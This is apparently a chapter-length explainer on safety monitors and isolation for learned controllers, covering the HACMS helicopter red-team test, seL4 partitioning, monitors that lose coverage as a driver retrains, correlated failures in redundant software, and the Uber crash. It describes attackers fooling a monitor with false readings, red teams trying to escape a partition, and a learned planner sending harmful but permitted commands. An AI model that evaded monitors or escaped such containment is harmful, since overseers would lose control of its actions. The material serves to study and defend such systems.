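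Even with the more cautious monitor, the attacker can force the fallback to take over at any chosen time by pushing the system towards its limit in a way that cannot be detected from the readings. A phone network loses some efficiency when this happens, but in an aircraft the fallback might be an abrupt pitch-down, which an attacker could trigger while passengers were out of their seats.

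## The Unmanned Little Bird helicopter and software partitioning

The attacker in Al-Eryani's simulation could only feed a monitor false readings, but an intruder who breaks into an aircraft's computers may be able to rewrite the monitor. In 2013, professional hackers gained that sort of control over a Boeing helicopter, the Unmanned Little Bird, and could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked.

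High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, set out to protect vehicles with formal verification, which is machine-checked mathematical proof that software behaves according to its specification. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how Boeing's engineers rebuilt the helicopter's software, and how the aircraft flew its course in February 2017 while the programme's "red team" attacked it.

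### Rebuilding the mission computer

The Unmanned Little Bird helicopter is 32 feet long, weighs 4,700 pounds and can fly with or without a pilot. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) describes its two computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and moves the controls. The mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs the camera. The mission computer's original software was a single program of 87,000 lines that ran on Linux.

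The two computers divided the functions but did not isolate them from each other. The red team broke in within an hour through flaws in third-party components. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the team then moved easily to the flight computer, although Boeing's engineers had been confident the system was immune.

Boeing rebuilt the mission computer's software in stages. The engineers first put the whole program, including Linux, inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one. This added no security because the whole program still ran in one virtual machine. They then split the program among several virtual machines with limited communication channels between them. Finally, they rewrote the most important parts as small, separate components and left the camera software, which they expected to have flaws, in Linux.

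| Part of the mission computer | How the engineers built it | What an intruder there could do |
|---|---|---|
| Communications, encryption and mission manager | Rewritten in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors | Send commands to the flight computer |
| Network software | Ordinary C code | Inject or alter messages, which encryption would expose |
| Camera software | Unverified code in a Linux virtual machine | Send wrong data to the mission manager, which checks it |

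Ivory prevents whole classes of software crash, but it does not prove that the mission manager gives the right commands. The flight computer also still ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system that nobody had formally verified. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. The flight computer's safety therefore depended heavily on what the mission computer let through.

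### What the kernel does

The partitions are only as strong as the kernel, the part of the operating system that separates them and has full control of the hardware. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, expects them to contain thousands of faults, based on the usual one to three bugs per thousand lines. The seL4 kernel, which Boeing used on the mission computer, has about 10,000 lines of C. Nearly everything else, including device drivers, runs as ordinary programs outside the kernel.

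A program under seL4 can use something only if it holds a capability, a token that names one object and lists what the holder may do with it. The camera's virtual machine held a capability to send messages to the mission manager, but none to write to the mission manager's memory. Researchers have proved that a component can never gain more authority than the access policy allows, or change data without the policy's permission. An intruder in the camera software could therefore directly affect only that virtual machine and the messages it could send.

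### The attack from inside the camera partition

DARPA gave the red team six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter, and the team failed. The programme then gave the team full control of the camera's virtual machine, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. The team also had the source code and design documents, but it could not get out of the partition.

The team tried again in flight, with two test pilots aboard, according to DARPA. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect the aircraft's safe operation. The safety pilot did not touch the controls, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

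This is strong evidence for isolation, because the attackers were skilled, knew the design and started from inside. DARPA overstates the result a little when it writes that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain in the partition. The kernel had proofs, but *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the argument connecting them to the security of the whole mission computer was still informal. The red team was also more careful in its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote. It called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack" and identified no breach of isolation in the verified components it assessed.

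### Partitions in certified aircraft

Aircraft makers partition software to protect against ordinary bugs as well as intruders. Running several programs on one computer saves weight and money, but NASA (1998) warned that programs of different criticality can safely share a computer only with strong assurance that they cannot interfere with each other.

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, gives each program an integrity level. Pautet (2020) matches level A with catastrophic failures and level C with major ones, whose probability must not exceed 10⁻⁵ per hour. *A Streamlined Approach Toward Automated Generation and Validation* (Lukić et al., 2025) explains that software of levels A to D may share a computer if partitions contain its faults. Without partitions, a level C program could corrupt a level A one, so it would need the same rigour. Partitioning lets engineers spend less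 on the planner, but the operating system that enforces the partitions must be as trustworthy as the most critical program it protects. NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, describes certified helicopter equipment that combined three levels in this way, including level A.

ARINC 653 standardises the partitions. Each has its own memory and its own slots in a repeating schedule. Suppose a helicopter's computer repeats a cycle every 20 milliseconds, and the planner, which normally needs 8 milliseconds, suddenly needs 14:

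| Time | Partition | Normal cycle | Planner overruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 ms | Flight control | Runs | Runs |
| 5–15 ms | Planner | Finishes at 13 ms | Still working at 15 ms, when the operating system suspends it |
| 15–20 ms | Camera | Runs | Runs |
| 20–25 ms | Flight control | Runs with the new plan | Runs on time with the old plan |
| 25–35 ms | Planner | Starts the next plan | Finishes the late plan at 29 ms |

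Flight control starts at 20 milliseconds in both cases. If each program ran until it finished, the planner would hold the processor until 19 milliseconds and the camera until 24, so flight control would start 4 milliseconds late. If the planner got stuck in an endless loop, flight control would not run at all.

The slot protects the flight controller's processor time but does not ensure that the plan arrives on time. Here the late plan reaches flight control at 40 milliseconds instead of 20. If the planner never finishes, the flight controller needs a safe response of its own, such as hovering. HACMS similarly required the aircraft to switch to a behaviour chosen in advance if the radio link failed.

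*Robust Resource Partitioning Approach for ARINC 653 RTOS* (2023) reports that many ARINC 653 systems still allocate some resources while running, rather than fixing them all in advance, which makes the systems harder to verify. It proposes that engineers set every memory region and share of processor time when they build the software. If partitions run on separate computers, a faulty computer could also flood the network they share. Rushby's *Partitioning and Protection* recommends a fixed schedule for the network as well, with separate units that control each computer's access to it.

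### What the seL4 proofs cover

According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, the central proof establishes that the kernel's C code does what its specification describes and nothing more. For some processors, another proof extends this to the machine code, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate the result. The security proofs establish that, without permission, a program cannot change another's data (integrity), interfere with its access to resources (availability) or learn its information (confidentiality).

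Heiser estimates that the first proof took 11 person-years and needed 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code. That effort is reasonable for a small kernel that many machines can share. The method is hard to apply to a learned planner, because such a proof needs a complete specification.

The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. Defects have appeared outside what the proofs cover. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a critical flaw that could crash the system, even in some verified configurations for 32-bit Arm processors. The proofs were still valid because they assume that operations on the processor's cache, its store of recently used data, work correctly, and the flaw was in those operations. Systems built with CAmkES, the component toolkit used in HACMS,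 do not give their components the permissions needed to trigger this flaw. The Foundation's *seL4 News* describes a later release, 17.0.0, that fixed further problems outside the proofs, several of them reported by the AI company Anthropic.

Configuration matters because the kernel enforces whatever access policy it is given, even a bad one. If an engineer mistakenly gives the planner write access to the flight controller's memory, seL4 will allow the planner to write there. A system the size of Little Bird's mission computer contains tens of thousands of objects and capabilities, too many to set up reliably by hand, so CAmkES generates the configuration from a diagram of the components. The builder also has to choose a version of the kernel that the proofs cover. Andronick's *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* points out that downloading seL4 does not by itself give anyone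 a verified system.

The proofs also assume that the hardware works as modelled. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code for Arm processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code that are assumed to be correct. Devices that write to memory without going through the processor, as many network cards do, could overwrite the kernel, and the proofs assume that they don't. Some computers have a unit that confines these devices to permitted memory, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* notes that none of the verified configurations take it into account.

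Timing has the weakest support. The confidentiality proof does not rule out one program inferring another's secrets from how long operations take, and Sison's *Verification and cross-domain communication update* describes the work to close this gap as ongoing. For a flight controller, meeting deadlines matters more. Heiser gives the example of a control loop that needs 20 milliseconds of processing every 100 milliseconds, while a network driver may interrupt it for up to 2 microseconds in every 10 microseconds. The driver takes at most a fifth of the processor's time, so the loop finishes within 25 milliseconds, well before its deadline.

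That calculation requires a limit on how long the kernel's own operations take. Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* explains that the original analysis covered older Arm chips and could not continue because Arm stopped publishing the necessary timings. Heiser reports a new analysis for open-source RISC-V processors. The version of seL4 that enforces these time budgets got its main correctness proof on RISC-V in 2026, and the Arm proof is still in progress. Heiser says the verification covers only one processor core. Cores usually share memory, so a busy planner on one could slow flight control on another even if neither could access the other's data.

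### A permitted command that causes a crash

Suppose engineers put a learned planner in its own partition on Little Bird and let it send waypoints to the flight computer. The planner sends a waypoint at 350 metres above sea level, on the far side of a hill that rises to 400 metres. The message is authentic and correctly formatted, and the helicopter often flies at that altitude. The kernel delivers the message intact. Flight control runs in its slot, follows the route accurately and hits the hill, even though every property in the seL4 proofs still holds.

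The red team's test did not cover software that has permission to command the aircraft. The camera software had no such permission, so confining it was enough. A planner needs that permission to do its job. Pautet's slides include a strict rule that a less critical function may not transmit to a more critical one on the same computer, but applying it to a planner would prevent the planner from steering the aircraft.

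HACMS deliberately did not try to block harmful commands from authorised users. Cofer and colleagues assumed that these users may give any order, "including commands that would crash or otherwise destroy" the aircraft. That assumption is defensible for a military operator, who may need to destroy a drone, but it makes much less sense for a neural network, because its unexpected orders are the reason for having a safety layer.

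Something therefore has to check what the command would do, as Auto GCAS does when it compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. *The Concept of an Autonomic Avionics Platform* (2021) combines such a check with partitions. A planner in one partition decides which aircraft functions should run and when, and a separate verification unit must approve each new arrangement before it takes effect. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a threat both to the HACMS approach and to run-time monitoring used alone, which is a reason to use them together.

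Isolation alone does not increase the coverage c in the formula λ × (1 − c) for a failure like the one at the hill. It keeps the planner from disabling the monitor or taking its processor time, so interference in flight does not reduce the coverage that engineers measured on the ground.

### Mission software on Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force is separating mission software from flight software on its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* describes a government-owned standard for the mission software, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). By February 2026, Collins had begun testing its mission software on General Atomics' YFQ-42A, and Shield AI was testing its own on Anduril's YFQ-44A.

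Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* reports that Collins' program, Sidekick, controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours, carrying out commands from an operator on the ground. The aircraft's automatic take-offs and landings use separate flight autonomy software. Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* reports that the aircraft makers are responsible for integrating the two.

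The benefits the Air Force names mostly concern buying and upgrading. Edwards Air Force Base's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* presents the flights as evidence that mission software can be "decoupled from specific vehicle hardware", which should increase competition and make new technology easier to integrate. In ASDNews' *Air Force Validates Open Architecture, Expands Collaborative* (2026), Colonel Timothy Helfrich says the service is not locked into a single vendor. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* calls mission autonomy "software sold separately" and stresses that it is easy to update. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, an unofficial summary of a magazine article, comes closer to a safety claim when it says that the AI pilots can change independently of the safety-critical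 flight software.

Dividing the functions and standardising the interface between them could account for all of these benefits. Flights on two kinds of aircraft are good evidence that the interface works when the mission software behaves properly. To test isolation as HACMS did, the Air Force would have to give a red team control of the mission software and see whether the team could corrupt or delay the flight software.

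Some of Little Bird's technology may reach military drones through Collins Aerospace. In a 2025 presentation, Collins reported that a research team had completed an initial integration of seL4 with RapidEdge, mission software that connects to a drone's autopilot through an adapter. The presentation is not evidence that any Collaborative Combat Aircraft runs seL4.

Easy updates also make it more important to check commands, because changes to the mission software can reduce a safety layer's coverage. A new version could comply fully with A-GRA and still command steeper dives or closer formations than the old one did.

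## A simulated car whose safety monitor helped less as its driver learned

A safety monitor's coverage, c, depends on which dangers the automated driver creates. A company that retrains its driver every few weeks might want to measure c once, test each new driver only enough to estimate λ, the rate at which it gets into danger, and calculate the accident rate as λ × (1 − c). Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this solution "illusory" because c may change with each new driver. They found no earlier study of how improving a learned component affects its monitor, so they ran one in simulation.

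### Five drivers and one monitor

The driver, or primary controller, was a single neural network that turned sensor data directly into driving commands. It learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score, and the team saved a copy at five stages of its training. The safety monitor stayed the same throughout and contained no machine learning. It used a lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser light, while the driver used other sensors. The monitor compared two successive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object, and it triggered emergency braking if the gap was too short for that speed.

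The team used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator whose town has 150 predefined locations. From each location, the car had to follow a route through 15 others. Default traffic was 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and three harder levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. Each combination of starting location and traffic level had four random seeds, so every driver faced 150 × 4 × 4 = 2,400 scenarios.

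Each driver first went through every scenario without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The team recorded its actions and replayed them with the monitor on. In the replay, the monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Any earlier alert counted as a false alarm and had no effect on the car. This kept the two runs comparable, since if the car had simply driven the route again, one needless stop early in the trip could have kept it from meeting the hazard that had caused the crash.

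This design shows exactly which crashes the monitor prevents, but it doesn't allow the monitor to cause any. On real roads, braking hard for no reason may cause a rear-end collision, so the results somewhat overstate the monitor's benefit.

### Fewer mistakes, about as many crashes

In default traffic, the five drivers produced these figures:

| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
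|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the driver's own crash rate fell by 42%, yet the car with its monitor crashed slightly more often. An engineer who measured coverage at stage 2 and assumed it still held at stage 5 would have predicted 0.29 × (1 − 0.76), or 0.070, crashes per kilometre. But coverage had fallen to 0.57, so the actual rate was 0.29 × (1 − 0.57), or 0.125, nearly 80% higher than predicted.

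Per 100 kilometres, the stage 2 driver would have crashed 50 times without the monitor, which prevented 38 of those crashes and left 12. The stage 5 driver would have crashed 29 times, and the monitor prevented between 16 and 17, again leaving about 12. Training removed 21 of the crashes the driver would have had alone, but the monitor also prevented about 21 fewer, because the driver had mostly learned to handle situations that the monitor could already handle.

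The rise from 0.120 to 0.125 is small enough that rounding in the published figures could account for it. The clearest reversal came when the team doubled the number of vehicles. Between the same two stages, the driver's own crashes fell by 26%, from 0.69 to 0.51 per kilometre, but coverage fell from 0.75 to 0.60. As a result, crashes with the monitor on rose by 18%, from 0.173 to 0.204 per kilometre. Terrosi and colleagues report no margins of error, and each of these figures comes from at most 600 runs with at most one crash per run, so by a rough calculation even the 18% rise could be chance. The fall in coverage is much too large to be chance. Averaged over the four traffic levels, the car had 0.154 crashes per kilometre at stage 2 and 0.174 at stage 5. If coverage had stayed constant, the stage 5 rate would have been 0.107.

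The simulated car drove so badly that even at stage 5 it would have crashed about once every three and a half kilometres without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues chose an immature driver so that they would have many crashes to count, and they don't expect the numbers to apply to real cars. They say the experiment proves that the effect exists, but not how common it is. The experiment also followed only one course of training, and a second might have gone differently.

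They ask whether training the driver on the monitor's alerts would make the problem worse. That seems likely, because the driver would learn to avoid exactly the situations the monitor detects.

They conclude that engineers must assess the driver and the monitor together each time the driver changes. A designer therefore can't always change the primary controller without verifying the safety layer again, because the monitor's measured coverage may no longer hold after retraining, even though a proof about the safe set still does.

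### Why failure rates do not multiply

Treating coverage as a property of the monitor alone is a version of an older mistake, assuming that a component and its backup fail independently. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, independence would mean that both fail together once in a million. That can be roughly right for hardware that wears out, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that it does not automatically hold for software, whose failures come from faults in the design.

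The idea of protecting software in this way dates from 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). In N-version programming, separate programmers write versions of a program from the same specification, and the computer takes a vote among their outputs. With three versions, the system gives the right answer if at least two do.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested the assumption behind the vote, which is that independently written versions of a program fail independently. They collected 27 independently prepared versions of one program. Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*, writes on his blog that each version went through a million automated tests. The versions were extremely reliable individually, but the number of tests on which more than one failed was,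 in Knight and Leveson's words, "substantially more than expected". They rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level.

Programmers can work in separate rooms and still find the same cases hard. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe the explanation that later mathematical models gave. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, that each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard ones, and that neither fails on the rest. Each program fails once in 1,000 demands overall. But the two fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, which is one in 10,000, a hundred times more often than multiplication suggests. This happens even though, on any particular hard demand, one program's failure makes the other's no more likely. In general:

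P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

p_A and p_B are the two programs' overall failure probabilities, and θ_A and θ_B are their chances of failing on a particular demand. The last term, the covariance, measures how much the demands that are hard for one program are also hard for the other. In the example, the covariance is about 10⁻⁴, roughly 100 times the product, which is 10⁻⁶.

The covariance can also be negative, if one component does well in the situations where the other does badly. That would be ideal for a safety monitor. In the simulated car, the covariance moved away from this ideal as the driver trained, because the remaining failures were increasingly ones that the lidar brake could not prevent either.

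Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that they misdescribed the work. The result covers one programming problem, and it doesn't show that a second version is useless. Littlewood and Rushby note that Knight and Leveson's experiments found considerable benefits on average, and that the diverse versions in Airbus's flight control software had built up massive operating experience with apparently no critical failure. But nobody can work out from the average how much a second version helps a particular aircraft.

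The question has become topical again because language models have made programs easy to write, and Shape of Code reports that people have begun generating many versions of a program from one specification. Versions from a single model are unlikely to fail more independently than versions written by 27 people.

### Testing to extreme reliability

Littlewood and Rushby explain that aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹ per hour, comes from a rough calculation. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten critical systems with ten possible catastrophic failures each, and none of these 100 failures should happen in the life of the fleet, each one may occur at most about once in 10⁹ hours.

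To be 95% confident of meeting that limit from testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, finds more generally that the standard statistical methods all require excessive amounts of testing at this level.

Using two versions gets round the problem only if they fail independently. Engineers could then test each version for about 100,000 hours, enough to support a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and multiply the two rates to get roughly 10⁻⁹. To check that the versions are independent, the engineers would have to observe how often both fail in the same hour, and if the claim is true they would wait about a billion hours to see it happen once. Butler and Finelli therefore argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification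 of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low rates, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to let engineers adopt it as an axiom.

Littlewood similarly describes the reliability levels that anyone can scientifically justify claiming for a single program as "relatively modest" in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. He and Rushby put the practical limit of testing at about one failure in 10,000 demands. Showing that level with 95% confidence takes some 30,000 realistic demands without a failure.

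### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system ran about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that its software had no faults, so the system was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system was hard-wired and far simpler, and it might have had no design faults.

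They call a channel "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure from a design fault, however long it operates. Assessors can't be certain that a channel is perfect, but they can give a probability that it isn't. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B, and let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. The bound then takes three steps:

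1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect B never fails, so P(A and B both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
3. B is either perfect or imperfect for all demands alike, so its imperfection gives no information about whether A fails on this one. Therefore P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

The third step would not work for two ordinary failure rates. If B fails on a demand, that demand is probably hard, so A is more likely to fail too. B's imperfection doesn't indicate that a demand is hard, because it was there before the demand arrived. The second step is very cautious, since it amounts to assuming that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This assumption removes the covariance between hard demands.

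The result holds for known values of p_A and p_B, but assessors have only estimates, and their doubts about the two channels may be connected. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a safety requirement, the assessors should worry that B's developers misunderstood it as well. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a single number, C, and assume the worst, that a shared fault makes the system certain to fail:

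P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are now the assessors' estimates, leaving aside the shared faults. In the worked example, A fails once in 1,000 demands, B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, and C is 10⁻⁵. The product of P_A and P_B adds another 10⁻⁵, so the system fails on at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵ of demands, or one in 50,000. If great effort reduced P_A and P_B to 10⁻⁴ each, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵. Beyond that point, only work on the shared causes helps. Partly for this reason, British assessors commonly reject claims of a failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system.

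The bound also holds only if either channel can bring the system to a safe state alone and the two share almost no machinery. B's perfection has to mean meeting the real safety requirement, not just the written specification.

P_B is harder to estimate than P_A. Engineers can estimate P_A by counting failures in tests, but nobody can count how often a one-off design turns out to be perfect, and a single failure in testing disproves a claim of perfection. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible for well-verified channels, but admit that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities. They quote a rule by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", which doesn't assume that the assessors' beliefs are independent. An assessor who is 95% confident that A fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and 90% confident that B's probability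 of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴, can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. The rule sets no limit on the probability of failure for the other 15%. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends this work to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

The simulated car's monitor let through at least a quarter of the crashes in nearly every condition, so its probability of imperfection is 1 and the bound equals the driver's own failure rate, as it would with no monitor. The monitor still prevented most of the crashes, but the only way to know how many is to measure them with the current driver.

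### Bounding needless interventions

At Sizewell, either channel can shut down the reactor, so a second channel also adds a second source of needless shutdowns. On an aircraft, one channel usually does the work while a monitor watches it and raises an alarm. Littlewood and Rushby derive separate bounds for dangerous failures that the monitor misses and for alarms that it raises without cause:

missed failures per hour ≤ M₁ + F_A × P_B1

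needless alarms per hour ≤ M₂ + F_B2 × P_B2

F_A is how often the working channel fails dangerously, and P_B1 is the probability that the monitor has any fault that could make it miss such a failure. P_B2 is the probability that the monitor has any fault that could cause a needless alarm, and F_B2 is how often needless alarms would occur if it had such a fault. M₁ and M₂ cover errors that come from anything the channel and monitor share, such as sensors.

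If the working channel fails dangerously 10⁻⁵ times an hour and P_B1 is 10⁻³, the monitor reduces the rate to 10⁻⁸ an hour, plus whatever the shared sensors add. The second bound is harder to satisfy because it does not include the working channel's reliability. Where a needless alarm is dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that P_B2 may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. If failure-free tests support an F_B2 of 10⁻³, however, a P_B2 of 10⁻³ is enough, because the product of the two is still 10⁻⁶. To compare designs, an assessor multiplies each bound by the harm that type of error causes and adds the results.

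American Airlines Flight 903 shows how dangerous a monitor's false alarm can be. In May 1997, the pilots of this Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank for a while. A monitor had detected roll rates above 40 degrees a second, which its designers considered physically implausible. It treated the readings as a sign of a faulty data connection and reset the connection, which blanked the displays, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor did what its specification required, so a proof that its code was correct would not have prevented the blackout.

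Suppressing needless alarms can also be dangerous. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers were supposed to pump fuel between the tanks, but the one in control had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit measured the fuel level independently and could generate a low-fuel warning. The aircraft's warning computer ignored that unit unless it registered both fuel computers as failed, which it had not. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this rule to avoid false warnings. The rule made the independent monitor's warning depend on the status of the computers it was supposed to check. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

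They would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have looked wrong much earlier in the flight and seems unlikely to cause false alarms. The choice of what to monitor can matter more than whether the monitor works perfectly, and a flawless program could still have a coverage of 0.57. Engineers might prove that a car's monitor always brakes when the lidar detects an object within braking distance, but the car would still hit a pedestrian who stepped out closer than that.

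### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Coverage doesn't count needless interventions, so a monitor that stopped the car permanently would score a perfect 1. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures to be read together. Safety gain is the danger the monitor removes. Residual hazard is the danger that remains. Availability cost is the useful work the machine loses because of the monitor.

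The danger without a monitor is the sum of the safety gain and the residual hazard, and coverage is the safety gain divided by that sum. For the simulated car in default traffic, the safety gain fell from 0.38 to 0.17 crashes per kilometre between stages 2 and 5, while the residual hazard stayed at about 0.12. This fits Guerin and colleagues' warning that all three measures apply only to the particular model and operating conditions tested.

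Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied the measures to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that it had not met in training. It was wrong on about 20% of them, by a strict standard that counted a detection as correct only if it overlapped closely with the runway's true outline. The team then added three monitors, each of which could reject an image:

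- The conditions monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach path.
- The image monitor compared properties such as brightness and saturation with those of the training images.
- The internal monitor compared values inside the network with the values that had accompanied correct detections.

The results are shares of all the images:

| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
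|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Internal | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

Together, the monitors caught 48% of the network's errors. Their combined gain was nearly the sum of their individual gains, so they mostly caught different errors. But they also rejected 39% of the images the network had got right. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is not yet good enough for a safety-critical system.

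The three monitors rejected about 41% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have produced a safety gain of 0.082 and an availability cost of 0.326, which is close to what they achieved. The internal monitor did much better than chance, since 38% of the images it rejected were ones the network got wrong, almost twice the overall error rate. The other two were close to chance on this test, but the conditions monitor isn't meant to predict errors. It keeps the network out of situations it wasn't designed for, including some it handles well.

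The ranking changed when the team degraded the images. With the heaviest random noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The internal monitor caught errors on fewer than 5% of all images and missed errors on 77%, probably because the noise disturbed both the network's answer and the internal values the monitor relied on. The image monitor, which doesn't depend on the network, left no residual hazard because it rejected every image, which is safe only if the pilot or another landing aid can take over.

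A monitor simple enough to be possibly perfect tends to have the same trade-off. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of emergency braking that relies on a laser alone. The laser can detect an object ahead but can't distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it may only need to slow down a little. Stopping for everything would make the car much less useful. Telling the two apart takes a camera and a neural network, and nobody can plausibly claim those are perfect.

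## The Uber and Cruise accidents and the safety layers of automated cars

The Volvo that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 had left the factory with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber had added its own experimental driving system, and Volvo's emergency braking was off whenever that system was driving. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk, and the car was travelling at about 45 mph. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away.

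### How Uber's software lost track of a pedestrian

Uber's software classed each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software predicted an object's path from the usual goal of its class and from its tracking history (the positions recorded so far). A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along the lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and began again.

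| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
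| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

A few consecutive positions would have shown that Herzberg was crossing towards the car's lane, but the software kept discarding them. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system reported no sensor failure. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres even within Uber's limits on braking.

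### One second without braking

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, when it could no longer steer round the pedestrian. It then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently for no reason. The worry had some basis. In the previous 18 months, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, although the NTSB does not say how many followed needless braking.

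The F-16's ground collision system also acts late to avoid false alarms, but early enough that a recovery can still succeed. Uber's software waited one second after detecting an emergency, even if that left too little time to avoid a crash.

After the delay, if the software calculated that braking within Uber's limits would prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as those limits allowed. If not, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though braking harder would have made the impact easier to survive. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

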